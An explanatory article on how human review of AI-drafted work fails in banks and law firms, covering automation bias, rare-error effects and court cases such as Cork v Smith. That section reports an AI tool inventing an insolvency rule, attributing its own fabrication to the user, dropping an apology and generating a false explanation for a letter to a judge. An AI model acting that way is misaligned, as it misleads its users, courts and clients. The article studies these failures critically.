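# Human review of AI-drafted work in banks, law firms and compliance teams: what happens to the second opinion when a draft looks finished

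## What a second review is for, and what a polished draft changes

Human review of AI-drafted work means that a person examines a document, analysis or recommendation that generative AI wholly or largely produced, before anyone acts on it. Banks, law firms and compliance teams have long had a second person check a colleague's work before money moves, a filing reaches a court or a new customer gets an account, and they now do the same with AI drafts. This practice developed around drafts written by people, in which weak spots tended to show. An AI draft can have fluent prose, a tidy layout and a full set of citations even if nobody has checked its content. That is a reason to suspect that review gets worse when AI supplies the draft, but testing this requires measuring the quality of review both before and after the change.

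### Who checks whom

The basic rule is the four-eyes check, which requires a second person to approve a piece of work before it takes effect. For example, when a loan officer proposes a business loan, a credit officer outside the sales team has to countersign it. The Core Principles for bank supervision, published by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, in Basel), use the term to cover segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* repeats that list almost word for word as a national rule. *Four Eyes Principle*, an entry in the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work for risk managers, adds that the second person must be independent and competent. By that standard, a signature is not enough if it comes from a junior who dare not refuse the boss or a colleague who cannot read a balance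 sheet.

Banks also call the rule maker-checker, especially in payment systems, where software enforces it. Kayhan (2024), in *Why Dual Approval Matters*, explains to Citi's business customers that the maker creates a payment request and the money doesn't move until the checker releases it. A checker might notice a mistyped account number. Kayhan also lists breaches of procedure, scams, stolen log-ins and fraud by staff as risks. But a payment request is short enough for a checker to compare every field with an invoice in about a minute, which nobody can do with a thirty-page credit memo.

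Banks use several layers of such checks. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), a chapter of guidelines from the international body of bank supervisors, sets out three lines of defence: the business units that take the risks, an independent risk function that checks them, and independent assurance, usually internal audit. Suppose a lending team rates the fraud risk of a new online loan as low, and the risk function makes its own assessment and disputes the rating. A year later, internal audit checks whether the risk function really challenged the rating or just filed the form. The Basel Committee wants the risk function, as the second line, to develop "an independent view" of the business unit's risks and controls and to produce evidence that it challenged them, which demands much more than a second signature.

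In a law firm, the second reader is usually a partner. An associate might draft advice on whether a creditor served a notice in time, and the partner reads it before it goes to the client under the firm's name. The partner mostly decides how closely to read, and often knows what that associate tends to get wrong.

Escalation means passing a doubtful case to someone with more authority or expertise. Under the BIS principles, for example, a bank's senior management decides whether to take on a customer who is a politically exposed person, such as a minister or a minister's wife. A fact triggers that escalation, but many others start only because a reader feels uneasy, and a draft that leaves the reader at ease will not prompt those. The fixed rule also fails if the draft doesn't mention that the customer is married to a minister.

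### Approving, checking and judging

All of these arrangements end in an approval, but the approval alone doesn't show what the approver did. Suppose a credit memo puts a haulage company's annual profit at £4.2 million, cites a clause of the bank's lending policy that allows loans of up to five times profit, and recommends lending £20 million.

A reviewer who reads the recommendation and asks whether it seems reasonable is approving a conclusion. This can catch a loan above the approver's limit, a borrower in an industry the bank avoids, or a recommendation that does not follow from the memo's own figures, but it cannot catch a wrong figure that is consistent with the rest of the memo.

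A reviewer can check the draft against its sources by opening the company's accounts and finding a profit of £2.4 million, or by looking up the clause and finding that it covers only property loans or doesn't exist. (False content like this, when an AI system presents it as fact, is called a hallucination.) The work is slow and dull, and it is good at catching errors in what the draft contains but bad at catching omissions. If the haulier's largest customer gave notice last month and the memo omits it, every line may match its source and the loan may still be a bad one.

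To find the missing customer, somebody has to go to the file and ask what a lender would want to know, ideally before reading the memo's answer. A second opinion, properly speaking, is an independent judgement like this, made by someone who has examined the evidence and not just the first person's conclusion. It takes the most effort, because the reviewer redoes much of the work. It can also fail, since both people may rely on the same misleading accounts, and a reviewer with a sound overall view of the borrower may never notice a wrong clause number.

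A reviewer who approves a conclusion is rubber-stamping only if they did no examination that could have led them to refuse it. For a small routine payment, checking that it makes sense may be enough. The problem arises when the firm's procedure relies on somebody having opened the file when nobody has.

### Where reviewers look

No reviewer checks everything, but human drafts give reviewers some help in deciding what to check. A gap or a bracketed note to self marks a point the writer had not settled. Clumsy wording often means the writer did not quite understand the material. A reviewer who sees a proposition of law with no case cited wonders whether there is one. The reviewer also knows who wrote the draft and how long it took, and reads the work of a careful associate who spent two days on the research less closely than that of a trainee who finished in an hour.

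These cues worked, as far as they did, because the same work produced the wording, the references and the content. Someone who gave a full citation had usually found the case. Generative AI breaks that link because it can produce a well-formed citation as easily as a vague sentence. Some cues disappear. The prose is even throughout, so a passage with an error reads like one without, and there is text where the gaps would have been. Other cues become misleading. An invented case comes with party names, a year and a page number, which reviewers used to take as signs of research. The associate's name on the covering email still serves as an assurance about the draft, although the associate may have spent ten minutes on it.

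Experience may not protect a reviewer from this. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes Leigh Coney, a consultant, who thinks experts are exposed because they have learned to size up work quickly. When the structure and tone are what they expect, he argues, their pattern recognition "signals 'acceptable' without triggering deeper analysis". Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, sees greater danger for people who lack expertise and so mistake fluency for correctness, while experts have internal standards to judge by. Neither view rests on a measurement of reviewers, and Stein's piece is an opinion essay with three AI tools in the byline. The two views are compatible, since a partner may know the insolvency rules well enough to recognise a false one and still read past it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) offers a little more evidence, from three rounds in which people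 evaluated answers from several language models. It attributes hidden errors to a mix of plausible wording, mental shortcuts and the burden of verification, but this is an interpretation of why reviewers miss errors, and it doesn't include a rate that a bank could use for planning.

Clumsy wording, however, was never a very good guide to errors, since plenty of sound lawyers write badly and some fluent ones are wrong. If reviewers responded to the loss of such cues by checking the sources, review could even improve, but it would take much more time. Patrick Hall, of the George Washington University School of Business, gave American Banker the hypothetical case of loan documents that an AI agent prepares in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying. The time it took to write a draft used to limit how fast drafts reached the reviewer, and AI largely removes that limit.

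### Bias, complacency, anchoring and rare errors

People who worry about weakened review tend to conflate several psychological effects. The distinctions matter because a remedy for one effect may do nothing for another.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. For example, an analyst might see that a bank statement contradicts the AI summary and still go with the summary. This can happen on the first day with a new system. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right, so it takes longer to develop. Hall says that if a reviewer comes in every day and finds nothing wrong, "your brain will tune out".

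Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on later judgement, whether a person or a machine wrote that answer. A reviewer who has read "low risk" at the top of a memo starts from there and adjusts, often by too little. Stein suggests that fluent AI text anchors readers even when it is wrong, which is plausible, but the essay includes no test of this. One could separate anchoring from automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, by giving reviewers the same draft under a colleague's name. That should reduce automation bias but leave anchoring in place.

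American Banker reports that 34% of 230 US bank professionals surveyed by Wolters Kluwer, a compliance software provider, chose automation bias as the human factor that posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework, more than chose any other answer. The survey measured bankers' concerns, so it doesn't show how often reviewers actually defer.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect has stronger quantitative evidence than anything else in this group, and it does not depend on trust in machines. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed it in the laboratory in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, with knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms as the motivating examples. A later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays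 contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

Experts also miss rare problems in their everyday work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so that cancers made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The comparison is imperfect because the settings differed in more than the share of cancers, and the radiologists knew they were in a study when they read the cases in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that motivation should if anything have been higher in the clinic,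 where the patients seemed real.

*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found the prevalence effect in trained security staff as well. *You shall not pass*, a set of experiments on fake IDs, is closer to compliance work. Participants made more errors on whichever kind of case was rarer, whether mismatched photos or genuine ones made up 20% of the total.

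Evidence is mixed on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite one experiment in which a second searcher reduced the effect and another in which a second searcher did not. They also list measures that failed, including a forced wait before answering and live feedback on which parts of the display the searcher had not yet looked at. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment on labelling rare cases, suggests that a second reader may not help because people who see similarly low rates of positives can drift towards the same mistakes, which combining their answers does not cancel out. Two bank reviewers who have both read six months of clean drafts may therefore miss the same error, even if they are formally independent.

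In experiments by Becker and colleagues, mixing 50 known targets, with feedback, into 250 ordinary trials did help. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones. A firm that trained its reviewers on invented citations might therefore make them better at spotting invented citations but not other errors.

Document review differs from visual search. Someone looking for a letter T among Ls knows a T on sight, but a false legal rule looks just like a true one, and nobody tells the reviewer what form the error will take. The 7% and 30% figures are therefore not estimates for credit memos, though the direction of the effect seems likely to carry over. If it does, then as AI drafts improve and errors become rarer, each remaining error may be more likely to get through, even if fewer get through in total.

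### What erosion would mean

These effects make it plausible that review erodes once AI supplies the drafts. That claim is testable only if erosion means that the same reviewers, given comparable drafts, catch fewer errors, spend less time, or escalate less often than before.

The detection rate, the share of defective drafts that a reviewer catches, is the most direct measure of whether review works. Review time and escalation rates are easier to collect but also easier to misread. A reviewer who spends less time may have become quicker, and escalations should fall when fewer cases are doubtful. Override rates, which Deloitte's *AI Workforce Transformation* recommends that banks track, have the same problem. The report treats a steady fall in how often reviewers overrule the AI, together with thin records of challenge, as a possible sign of automation bias. In its invented example, a credit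 team's overrides drop sharply over eighteen months while the model's accuracy holds steady. Without the steady accuracy, the drop could not be taken as a sign of automation bias, because reviewers should overrule a better model less often.

A low detection rate does not by itself show that review has declined either. *EduPanel* (2026), which studied an AI system that rates teaching videos, planted errors in the system's output and asked experts to verify it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. That is worrying for anyone who relies on expert review, but there is no earlier figure to show a fall. The experts also seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21% where the AI output was wrong and 17% where it was right. Reviewers can apparently have doubts about a draft and still leave their decision unchanged, and a count of final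 approvals would not show those doubts.

A single failure shows even less about whether review has become less effective. Partners and credit officers missed errors long before AI, and errors that surface in court get more attention than those caught in review. In Cork v Smith, a senior associate and a partner both missed a false insolvency rule, but we can't tell whether their review had worsened without knowing how many false rules they used to catch.

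## A false insolvency rule that passed a senior associate and a partner

In the High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), Judge Mullen describes how solicitors at Pinsent Masons, an international law firm, sent the court a letter quoting an insolvency rule that does not exist, then a second letter giving a false explanation of the first. This failure of review is unusually well documented because the court obtained both the reviewers' sworn accounts and the drafter's conversations with the AI tool.

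### The court's query and the invented rule

An insolvency practitioner who changes firm may leave behind appointments at many companies, which a court can transfer to a successor in a single block transfer order. Pinsent Masons applied for one on 17 March 2026. In the draft order, it also asked the court to grant the departing practitioner "release", meaning freedom from liability for what he had done in the role. A court can arrange this for the administrator of a company. But when a court removes the liquidator of a company in voluntary liquidation, section 173 of the Insolvency Act 1986 leaves release to the Secretary of State. Some practitioners think the court has the power anyway, and Judge Mullen did not settle the point. On 20 March the court office passed on the judge's question: "What power is there to order release?"

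A recently qualified solicitor, called Lawyer A in the judgment, handled the case day to day with Samantha Poulton, a senior associate who qualified in 2018. Steven Cottee, a partner since 2012 with over 25 years' experience, supervised them both.

Lawyer A put the question to an AI tool the firm was piloting. The first answer relied on rule 12.39 of the Insolvency Rules 2016, which is about inspecting court files. Lawyer A then asked about rule 12.37, which the application named, and the tool's answer was that paragraph (5) expressly allowed release. The real paragraph (5) only deals with who may apply when an outgoing office-holder is an administrator. When asked for the contents of section 173, the tool produced a version in which the court fixes the release date of a liquidator it removes. Later in the same conversation, it generated a proposal to concede to the judge that the section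 contained no express power. The two accounts of section 173 contradict each other, and checking the Act would have shown that the first was wrong.

Lawyer A then asked for the exact words of rule 12.37(5). The tool generated a quotation with two lettered parts, the first being "the release of the outgoing officeholder". It added a warning that the wording might be inexact and a recommendation to check it on legislation.gov.uk, the government's free database. Even the warning was misleading, because it implied that the substance of the rule was settled and only the exact wording was in doubt.

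Lawyer A emailed the rule to Poulton the same day, with the quotation in bold, and called the court's query strange. The email did not mention AI or the warning. After a court once refused to release some liquidators, Poulton had searched the Insolvency Act herself and found no express power. According to Judge Mullen's account of her evidence, she thought Lawyer A had found something she had missed, which seemed plausible to her because other courts had granted release. Without opening the rule, she asked Lawyer A to draft a letter setting out "the Rule you've found".

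### Two approvals on 30 March

Lawyer A came back from holiday on 30 March, had the tool draft the letter, and sent it to both supervisors a little after noon. Cottee replied at 1.10pm that it looked "good to go". He told the High Court that he had taken the quoted text at face value without checking it. At 2pm Poulton approved an accompanying email to the client and said she was still checking the letter. At 2.10pm she said the letter was "fine". By her own account, she gave it only a cursory review because Cottee had already checked it.

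The partner therefore had the letter for about an hour before approving it, and the senior associate had it for about two. We don't know how much of that time either of them spent reading it. To check the rule, they needed to look up one numbered paragraph on a free website.

At 2.27pm, after both approvals, Lawyer A asked the tool again what the rule said. It repeated the invented text and again recommended verifying it before filing. It also suggested attaching a copy of the rule to the letter, which would have required someone to find the rule. Lawyer A then asked the tool to search for the wording, and the search failed. When asked where the quotation had come from, the tool attributed it to Lawyer A's own message. The message did contain the quotation, but only because Lawyer A had repeated the tool's text when requesting the letter.

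Lawyer A then described the text as more of a paraphrase. The tool replied at 2.42pm that Lawyer A could either quote the verified wording or drop the quotation marks and present the passage as a paraphrase, and it strongly recommended the first. Lawyer A sent the letter for filing at 2.51pm.

Lawyer A had removed the quotation marks before sending the letter, but the text was still set apart in italics after the words "provides as follows". Poulton told the court that she did not know about the change. Neither supervisor, then, had approved the exact letter that the judge received. Lawyer A could edit and send the letter after the checks, which a maker-checker payment system would not allow.

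### The judge's check and the second letter

Judge Mullen read the letter after the Easter vacation. He had looked at that chapter of the rules from time to time and never come across such a power. He looked up rule 12.37(5) on legislation.gov.uk and in a practitioner text, read the neighbouring rules in case the number was wrong, and searched the Insolvency Rules for phrases from the quotation. He did not find the quoted text and suspected an AI hallucination. On 14 April the court office asked the firm where the words came from and why it had said a rule contained powers that it did not.

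Lawyer A took this email to the tool as well. The tool first attributed the invented wording to paragraph (8) instead, which is about a schedule to the application. Lawyer A then pasted in the whole of rule 12.37, and the tool correctly answered that the wording appeared nowhere in the rule and that the honest course was to admit this and withdraw the claim. A later draft included an "unreserved apology" to the court. Lawyer A replied, "I don't think we should apologise", and the tool removed it.

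Lawyer A also asked the tool for a reason the firm had cited paragraph (5), and it generated one. On the available evidence, Judge Mullen considered that reason untrue, because nobody had thought about the paragraph in that way when the firm wrote the first letter.

Meanwhile Poulton asked Lawyer A where the text had come from and said that if it was a summary, the letter needed to explain that. Lawyer A confirmed that it was. Poulton assumed there was legal reasoning to report, and told Lawyer A to apologise and describe the text as a summary conclusion "drawn from X Y and Z". Lawyer A pasted her message into the chat word for word, and the tool invented the reasoning, supplying provisions to stand for X, Y and Z.

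The tool's output again included a warning, this time to make sure the explanation matched how the wording had arisen. When Lawyer A insisted that the first letter had not presented the text as a quotation, the tool's output contradicted this. The next draft still stated that the firm had not intended a direct quotation.

Poulton approved the second letter, and this time she checked the provisions it cited. They were real, but the explanation based on them was false. She told the High Court that the reference to paragraph (5) had confused her, but that she was concentrating on urgently explaining what she took to be a misunderstanding. She did not escalate the letter to Cottee, who apparently did not know that the judge had challenged the first one.

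The letter reached the court on 15 April, and the next day the judge ordered its writer and the responsible partner to explain themselves in witness statements. The firm produced 59 pages of chat transcripts, referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), the regulator for England and Wales, and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. The clients moved to another firm and got their transfer order on 8 May. Judge Mullen held a hearing on 18 May and gave judgment on 22 May. He publicly admonished the firm and the two supervisors, Poulton and Cottee, but accepted that neither supervisor had meant to mislead him. He decided not to pursue contempt proceedings against Lawyer A and left the rest to the SRA.

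### Why the warnings stayed with the drafter

The chat contained several plain statements of doubt from the tool, but only Lawyer A could see it. The supervisors received an email and a letter that included the quotation without its caveat. Even a more careful drafter would have left some of the doubt out of the letter, because a letter to a judge cannot include a note that its author is not fully confident of the law. The drafter has to tell the reviewer about any doubt separately, for instance in a covering note. Neither Poulton nor Cottee asked for one, and neither knew that Lawyer A had used AI on this application, although Poulton knew that Lawyer A used it from time to time.

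The warning of 20 March could have reached Poulton ten days before filing. The warnings on 30 March came after both approvals, when the supervisors had no reason to look at the letter again. Judge Mullen thinks the firm would probably not have sent the letter in that form if Lawyer A had explained why the quotation marks were gone. A rule that documents must go back to their reviewer after any later edit might have prompted that explanation. The judge also expects juniors to tell supervisors when they have used AI and whether they have checked its output, but this relies on disclosure by the same person who did not mention the warnings.

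### Testing the explanations

Lawyer A's inexperience partly explains what happened. Judge Mullen suggests that Lawyer A may not have realised that there was no reasoning behind the invented text, and so kept asking the tool to reveal it. But a newly qualified solicitor knows how to look up a rule, and the tool's output even named the website. Inexperience also doesn't explain why the supervisors missed the error. Poulton says she had not heard of AI hallucinations, but she didn't need to know about them to check the Insolvency Rules.

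Her experience may have worked against her. She had looked for this power and not found it, which was good evidence that the quotation was wrong. Instead, she took the quotation as evidence that her search had been incomplete. This had some basis, since she had searched the Act and the supposed power was in the Rules. The judge was in much the same position, but he knew the Rules better, and when the quotation surprised him, he looked the rule up.

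Weak supervision fits the facts better. Poulton and Cottee both accept that they should have checked the quotation, and the judge thinks that a check by either of them would have stopped the letter. The firm got less from having two reviewers than it might have expected, because the first took the text at face value and the second was less careful because of the first's review. But calling the supervision weak mostly restates the failure, without explaining why two experienced lawyers thought that this passage did not need checking.

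One possible reason is that the application was routine. Nobody opposes a block transfer, so no other lawyer was going to read the letter looking for mistakes, and Judge Mullen says this makes the court particularly vulnerable. Lawyer A had also built the papers from precedents the firm had used before. But the letter itself was not routine, because its whole purpose was to answer a pointed legal question from a judge. The judge still checked it, even though he was dealing with the application as part of his daily electronic paperwork, for which the court sets aside no specific time.

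The look of the rule probably mattered too. The invented text used the phrase "in an order made under this rule", as a real rule might, and had a paragraph number and lettered parts. The judge says the supervisors might have expected a qualified solicitor to quote words as statute only after finding them in an authoritative source. But Poulton first accepted the quotation in an ordinary email, days before she had a finished-looking draft to review, so it was the quotation that persuaded her. Appearance explains even less about the second letter, which she approved despite noticing that the reference to paragraph (5) made no sense. By then she had accepted that the text was a summary, and she read the letter as an attempt to explain that summary.

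Automation bias cannot explain the supervisors' approvals, because they trusted what they thought was a colleague's research. It may well apply to Lawyer A, who the judge says had "misguided faith" in the tool.

The evidence for these explanations is limited. Nobody cross-examined the witnesses, Lawyer A gave no statement, and Judge Mullen stresses that he makes no final findings of fact about the lawyers. He assumes Lawyer A did not look up the rule because that is the more charitable reading, as he struggles to see how someone who had read the real paragraph could honestly have sent the letter. He also accepts that all three lawyers worked under pressure at times, but he cites no hours or caseloads and mentions no deadline for the first letter, so time pressure on 30 March is a guess. There is some evidence of it for the second letter, because Poulton herself referred to urgency. Judge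 Mullen also does not say whether Poulton and Cottee would have checked the quotation had they known its origin.

### The duty to check and to supervise

The High Court had stated the duty a year earlier in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), usually called Ayinde. Lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or address a court. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on somebody else's AI research, just as it would if a trainee had done the work by hand. The SRA's code of conduct also makes solicitors accountable for work that others do on their behalf.

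That judgment covered two cases, and review had failed in both. In the first, a pupil barrister (a trainee) drafted a homelessness claim for a law centre and cited five cases that do not exist. She denied using AI for her research. The court thought she had either deliberately made up the citations or used AI and untruthfully denied it. The law centre's practice was not to verify citations supplied by barristers. When the opposing solicitor wrote to say the cases did not exist, she drafted a reply that dismissed the matter and asked someone at the law centre to review it. The supervising solicitor approved it on condition that "me" and "I" were changed to "we".

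In the second case, a claim for £89.4 million, a solicitor relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI tools. Eighteen of the 45 citations put before the court were to cases that do not exist. One invented decision was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The High Court concluded that publishing guidance on its own was "insufficient", and called on heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators to take practical and effective measures.

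The Upper Tribunal went further on supervision in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an immigration case in which "UK" is an anonymous appellant. The tribunal heard it with a second case, in which a solicitor who was also his firm's compliance officer filed a claim that his brother had drafted. The claim cited four authorities that the judge could not find as cited. The solicitor told the panel that his staff had no means of using AI, and the panel pointed out that anybody with access to Google has access to AI. The panel had asked Google's AI about an invented case from the other matter, and slightly different versions of the same question produced different sets of judges who had supposedly decided it.

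The tribunal considers it "neither here nor there" whether a trainee or ChatGPT inserted a false citation. The qualified lawyer in charge must make sure that somebody checks the document. The panel thinks a supervisor who misses a junior's false citation is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses one of their own, because the supervisor has also failed to help the junior develop. On the tribunal's judicial review claim form, a lawyer must now sign a statement of truth that each authority exists, that the citation leads to it, and that it supports the point made. Nobody can honestly confirm the last of these without reading the authority. The form would not have covered the Pinsent Masons letter, which went to a different court as ordinary correspondence.

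The Upper Tribunal warned about "non-specialist" AI such as ChatGPT and praised legal AI programs used by trained people. Pinsent Masons, however, was piloting its tool under the firm's policy. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability*, a barristers' commentary, cites Cork v Smith as proof that poorly supervised reliance on AI is dangerous even when the system is custom-built or specially adapted.

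Professional guidance repeats the same duties. Legal Cheek's *AI is no substitute for junior lawyers, Law Society warns* (2026) reports on an October 2026 practice note from the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body. Under the note, solicitors cannot transfer responsibility to an AI system and must ensure appropriate human oversight and verification of AI-generated documents and references. They must also remain able to do and scrutinise legal work without AI, which the courts had not stressed in the same way. This ability matters for review because trainees who never do the research by hand may later lack the knowledge to doubt a false rule.

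Mondaq's *AI And In-house Legal Practice* describes two other documents. The Law Society's general guidance on generative AI, updated in June 2026, applies a solicitor's duties to AI use by anyone they supervise and recommends keeping proportionate records of how lawyers use the tools. In its warning notice of 17 August, the SRA cites both Ayinde and Cork v Smith and threatens to discipline solicitors who disregard the notice. The threat has some weight because the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal has now struck off a lawyer for misusing AI, the first such case according to HSF Kramer's *Cross-examining AI* (2026).

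### Whether ordinary supervision is enough

Lawyers disagree about whether these duties need a new kind of review or just more diligent use of the old kind. SHMA (2026), a law firm's commentary on Cork v Smith, takes the second view and treats the case as more about professional responsibility than technology. There is good support for this view. The checks that would have stopped the first letter are older than generative AI, and the judge did them with a website and a book. The Upper Tribunal also supports it by treating the mistake the same whether a trainee or a chatbot made it.

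Pinsent Masons' AI policy already warned of fabricated output, told staff to fact-check what AI produced, and required a suitably qualified person to check AI-assisted client work "in the usual way". Two qualified people did approve the letter. Mason writes in *Training officers of the court in the age of AI* that the judgment alarmed law firm leaders, and notes that most earlier cases had involved individuals using AI without much oversight or suitable safeguards.

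In Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), Rafael Patron, an Italian AI specialist, argues for redesigning the review process. In his example, a trainee brings a partner a research note drafted with AI that cites six genuine authorities. The partner checks the citations, finds the conclusion convincing and signs. The note may still apply the wrong test or omit a point that would have changed the advice, and checking citations won't reveal either error. Patron would sort AI-assisted work by the consequences of an error, with a light review for covering letters and a much closer one where AI has shaped the legal reasoning.

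His criticism of citation checks is right, as Poulton's review of the second letter shows. She confirmed that the provisions existed but missed that the account of how the firm had used them was untrue. His sorting scheme is harder to apply. The Pinsent Masons letter belonged in the top category because AI had supplied the whole legal argument, but a supervisor who did not know this would have seen only a short letter in an administrative matter.

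In Legal Futures' *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong* (2026), Patrick Herald, who writes for a legal software supplier, doubts that training will fix the problem. He describes an April 2026 case in which a paralegal researched with AI, a consultant solicitor signed a statement of truth without checking the documents, and a director filed an argument that she claimed not to have reviewed. Opposing counsel found the wrong citations. The director later told the court in a witness statement that the firm had learned its lesson, and attached a new certificate from an online AI course. The statement of truth in that witness statement used outdated wording. Herald also reports 81 confirmed or suspected UK cases in one tracker of AI hallucinations and 2,149 in a worldwide database. These counts can't settle whether he is right, because they include only errors that somebody caught and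 leave out the drafts in which ordinary supervision worked.

The two sides are partly talking about different errors. Ordinary checking is enough to catch an invented rule, provided that somebody does it. The redesign needed there is modest. The drafter attaches a copy of the source, and the reviewer approves the final version. To check a plausible analysis built on real cases, the reviewer has to work through the legal problem again, and no citation rule will make that quick. Cork v Smith is strong evidence that firms need the first change. It is much weaker evidence that reviewers need to redo the analysis, because nobody at the firm did the ordinary check on the first letter, so the case cannot show what that check would miss when done properly. A firm also can't easily find out how well its own supervisors do. Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026) points out that neither the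 SRA nor the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, yet provides a practical way to assess whether a lawyer's oversight of AI-assisted work is effective.

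## Court documents that failed or skipped an existing review step

Nobody at Pinsent Masons opened the rule in Cork v Smith, so that case can't show how well a dedicated citation check works on an AI draft. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, had such a check, but in April 2026 it still filed a motion citing invented authorities. Two other American episodes went wrong differently. A lawyer for the insurer State Farm believed that her software had checked the citations, and two federal judges issued AI-assisted orders that, by their own account, had never gone through review.

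### Sullivan & Cromwell's citation review

The firm represents the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, part of a Cambodian group. US prosecutors have charged the group's founder over an alleged investment fraud and forced-labour compounds. On 9 April the firm filed an emergency motion for provisional relief, which is temporary protection while the court considers the main request. It filed under chapter 15 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets foreign liquidators seek help from an American court.

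Boies Schiller Flexner, an opposing law firm, found the errors. City AM's *Elite law firm apologises for AI 'hallucinations' in bankruptcy case* reports that the firm told the court the motion quoted words that "do not appear in chapter 15" and misquoted or misidentified several decisions. Legal Cheek reports that one cited case did not exist. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, learned of the problem on Thursday 16 April and wrote to the judge that Saturday.

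Dietderich's letter, quoted in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026), described two safeguards. The first was the firm's AI policy, which included two compulsory training modules and an instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". According to Wilbur's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (2026), the office manual requires lawyers to check all AI output independently before it leaves the firm. Dietderich admitted that the people who prepared the motion had not followed the policy. The second safeguard was the firm's general review of legal citations, which applies whether or not anyone has used AI. That review missed the invented citations as well as other errors, which Dietderich attributed "in whole or in part" to manual error.

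A schedule attached to the letter lists about 40 corrections to the motion, the petition, two procedural motions and some supporting declarations, but not all of them are for AI hallucinations. Some fix quotations that are not in the cited cases. Others fix a page or volume number, or the format of references to Amnesty International and UN reports. Wilbur reports that the firm reread everything it had filed in the matter and found only clerical errors outside the motion, so by the firm's account all the AI errors were in the motion. The published accounts of the letter don't give a separate total for the AI errors, and the phrase "in whole or in part" suggests that the firm could not always tell which errors came from the AI.

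The reviewers missed both the manual errors and the AI's inventions, which suggests that the firm's review of this motion was weak in general. If they had caught the manual errors and missed only the inventions, that would suggest that the AI text had made them less careful. A careful person might overlook a wrong volume number in any document, but a nonexistent case should be about the easiest error for a citation check to find, because a search for it brings up nothing. Most likely, nobody ran the search for that citation, or somebody ran it and didn't follow up.

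Joe Patrice's explanation in the Above the Law article is that, as AI takes over more of the drafting, people join the process later and edit with a slightly "lighter red pen". He concedes that he doesn't know how automated Sullivan & Cromwell's process was, so he is guessing about the firm. CNA's *Sullivan & Cromwell law firm apologizes for AI 'hallucinations' in court filing* reports that the letter did not name the AI program, and according to Legal Cheek the firm has not disclosed which lawyers were responsible. Outsiders can't test Patrice's explanation without knowing who checked the motion and what they thought they were checking.

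Patrice proposes that a junior lawyer print out every case and check it line by line, and that a mid-level lawyer then do the same. This would have caught the missing case, but it would cost a lot. The second check is only worth paying for if the mid-level lawyer doesn't relax because the junior has already checked the document. In Cork v Smith, Poulton relaxed in this way after the partner's approval.

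### A check that the lawyer thought the software had done

State Farm's outside lawyers had to explain false citations in a lawsuit brought by Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga, a homeowner in California. She sued after a fire and a rebuilding project that she says was never completed, partly because of delays involving State Farm. The insurer disputes liability. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, reports that her lawyers told the Los Angeles Superior Court on 7 August 2026 that they could not find cases cited in State Farm's pretrial filings. Jacquelene Robinson, one of the insurer's lawyers, then reviewed the filings and reported that seven citations across eight filings were to cases that did not exist. She also found wrong case names and false quotations.

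Robinson had used Irys, an AI tool built for legal work. In a court filing quoted by LAist, a Los Angeles news site, she said she had thought Irys was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a long-established legal database, and that it "performed an internal cite check". She now accepted that she was wrong.

Her belief had some basis. According to Brinsa, the current Irys documentation describes a citation check, separate from the drafting function, which confirms that a case exists, that the citation is accurate and that the case is still good law. Brinsa adds that this doesn't establish which features Robinson had or what she saw on her screen. If the check was available to her, she could have looked for its results to see whether it had run. A colleague reviewing her filings could have asked for the same results, and would have learned more from them than from an assurance that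 the citations had been checked.

Skipping the check would have been unsafe even with a real connection to Westlaw. Some legal AI tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a database and then write an answer from what they find. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Current products may do better. But in April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used Westlaw's own AI product, CoCounsel, a federal appeals court warned that the risk persists "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", according to the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026).

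Robinson's account may be self-serving, since a lawyer explaining false citations to a court has every reason to describe an honest misunderstanding. It also covers only her own checking. Kenneth Katel, the lead trial counsel, apologised to the court and to Meni-Siliga, but it is unclear from his apology whether he was also supposed to check the citations. If he was, a human review failed, in addition to the software check that never took place.

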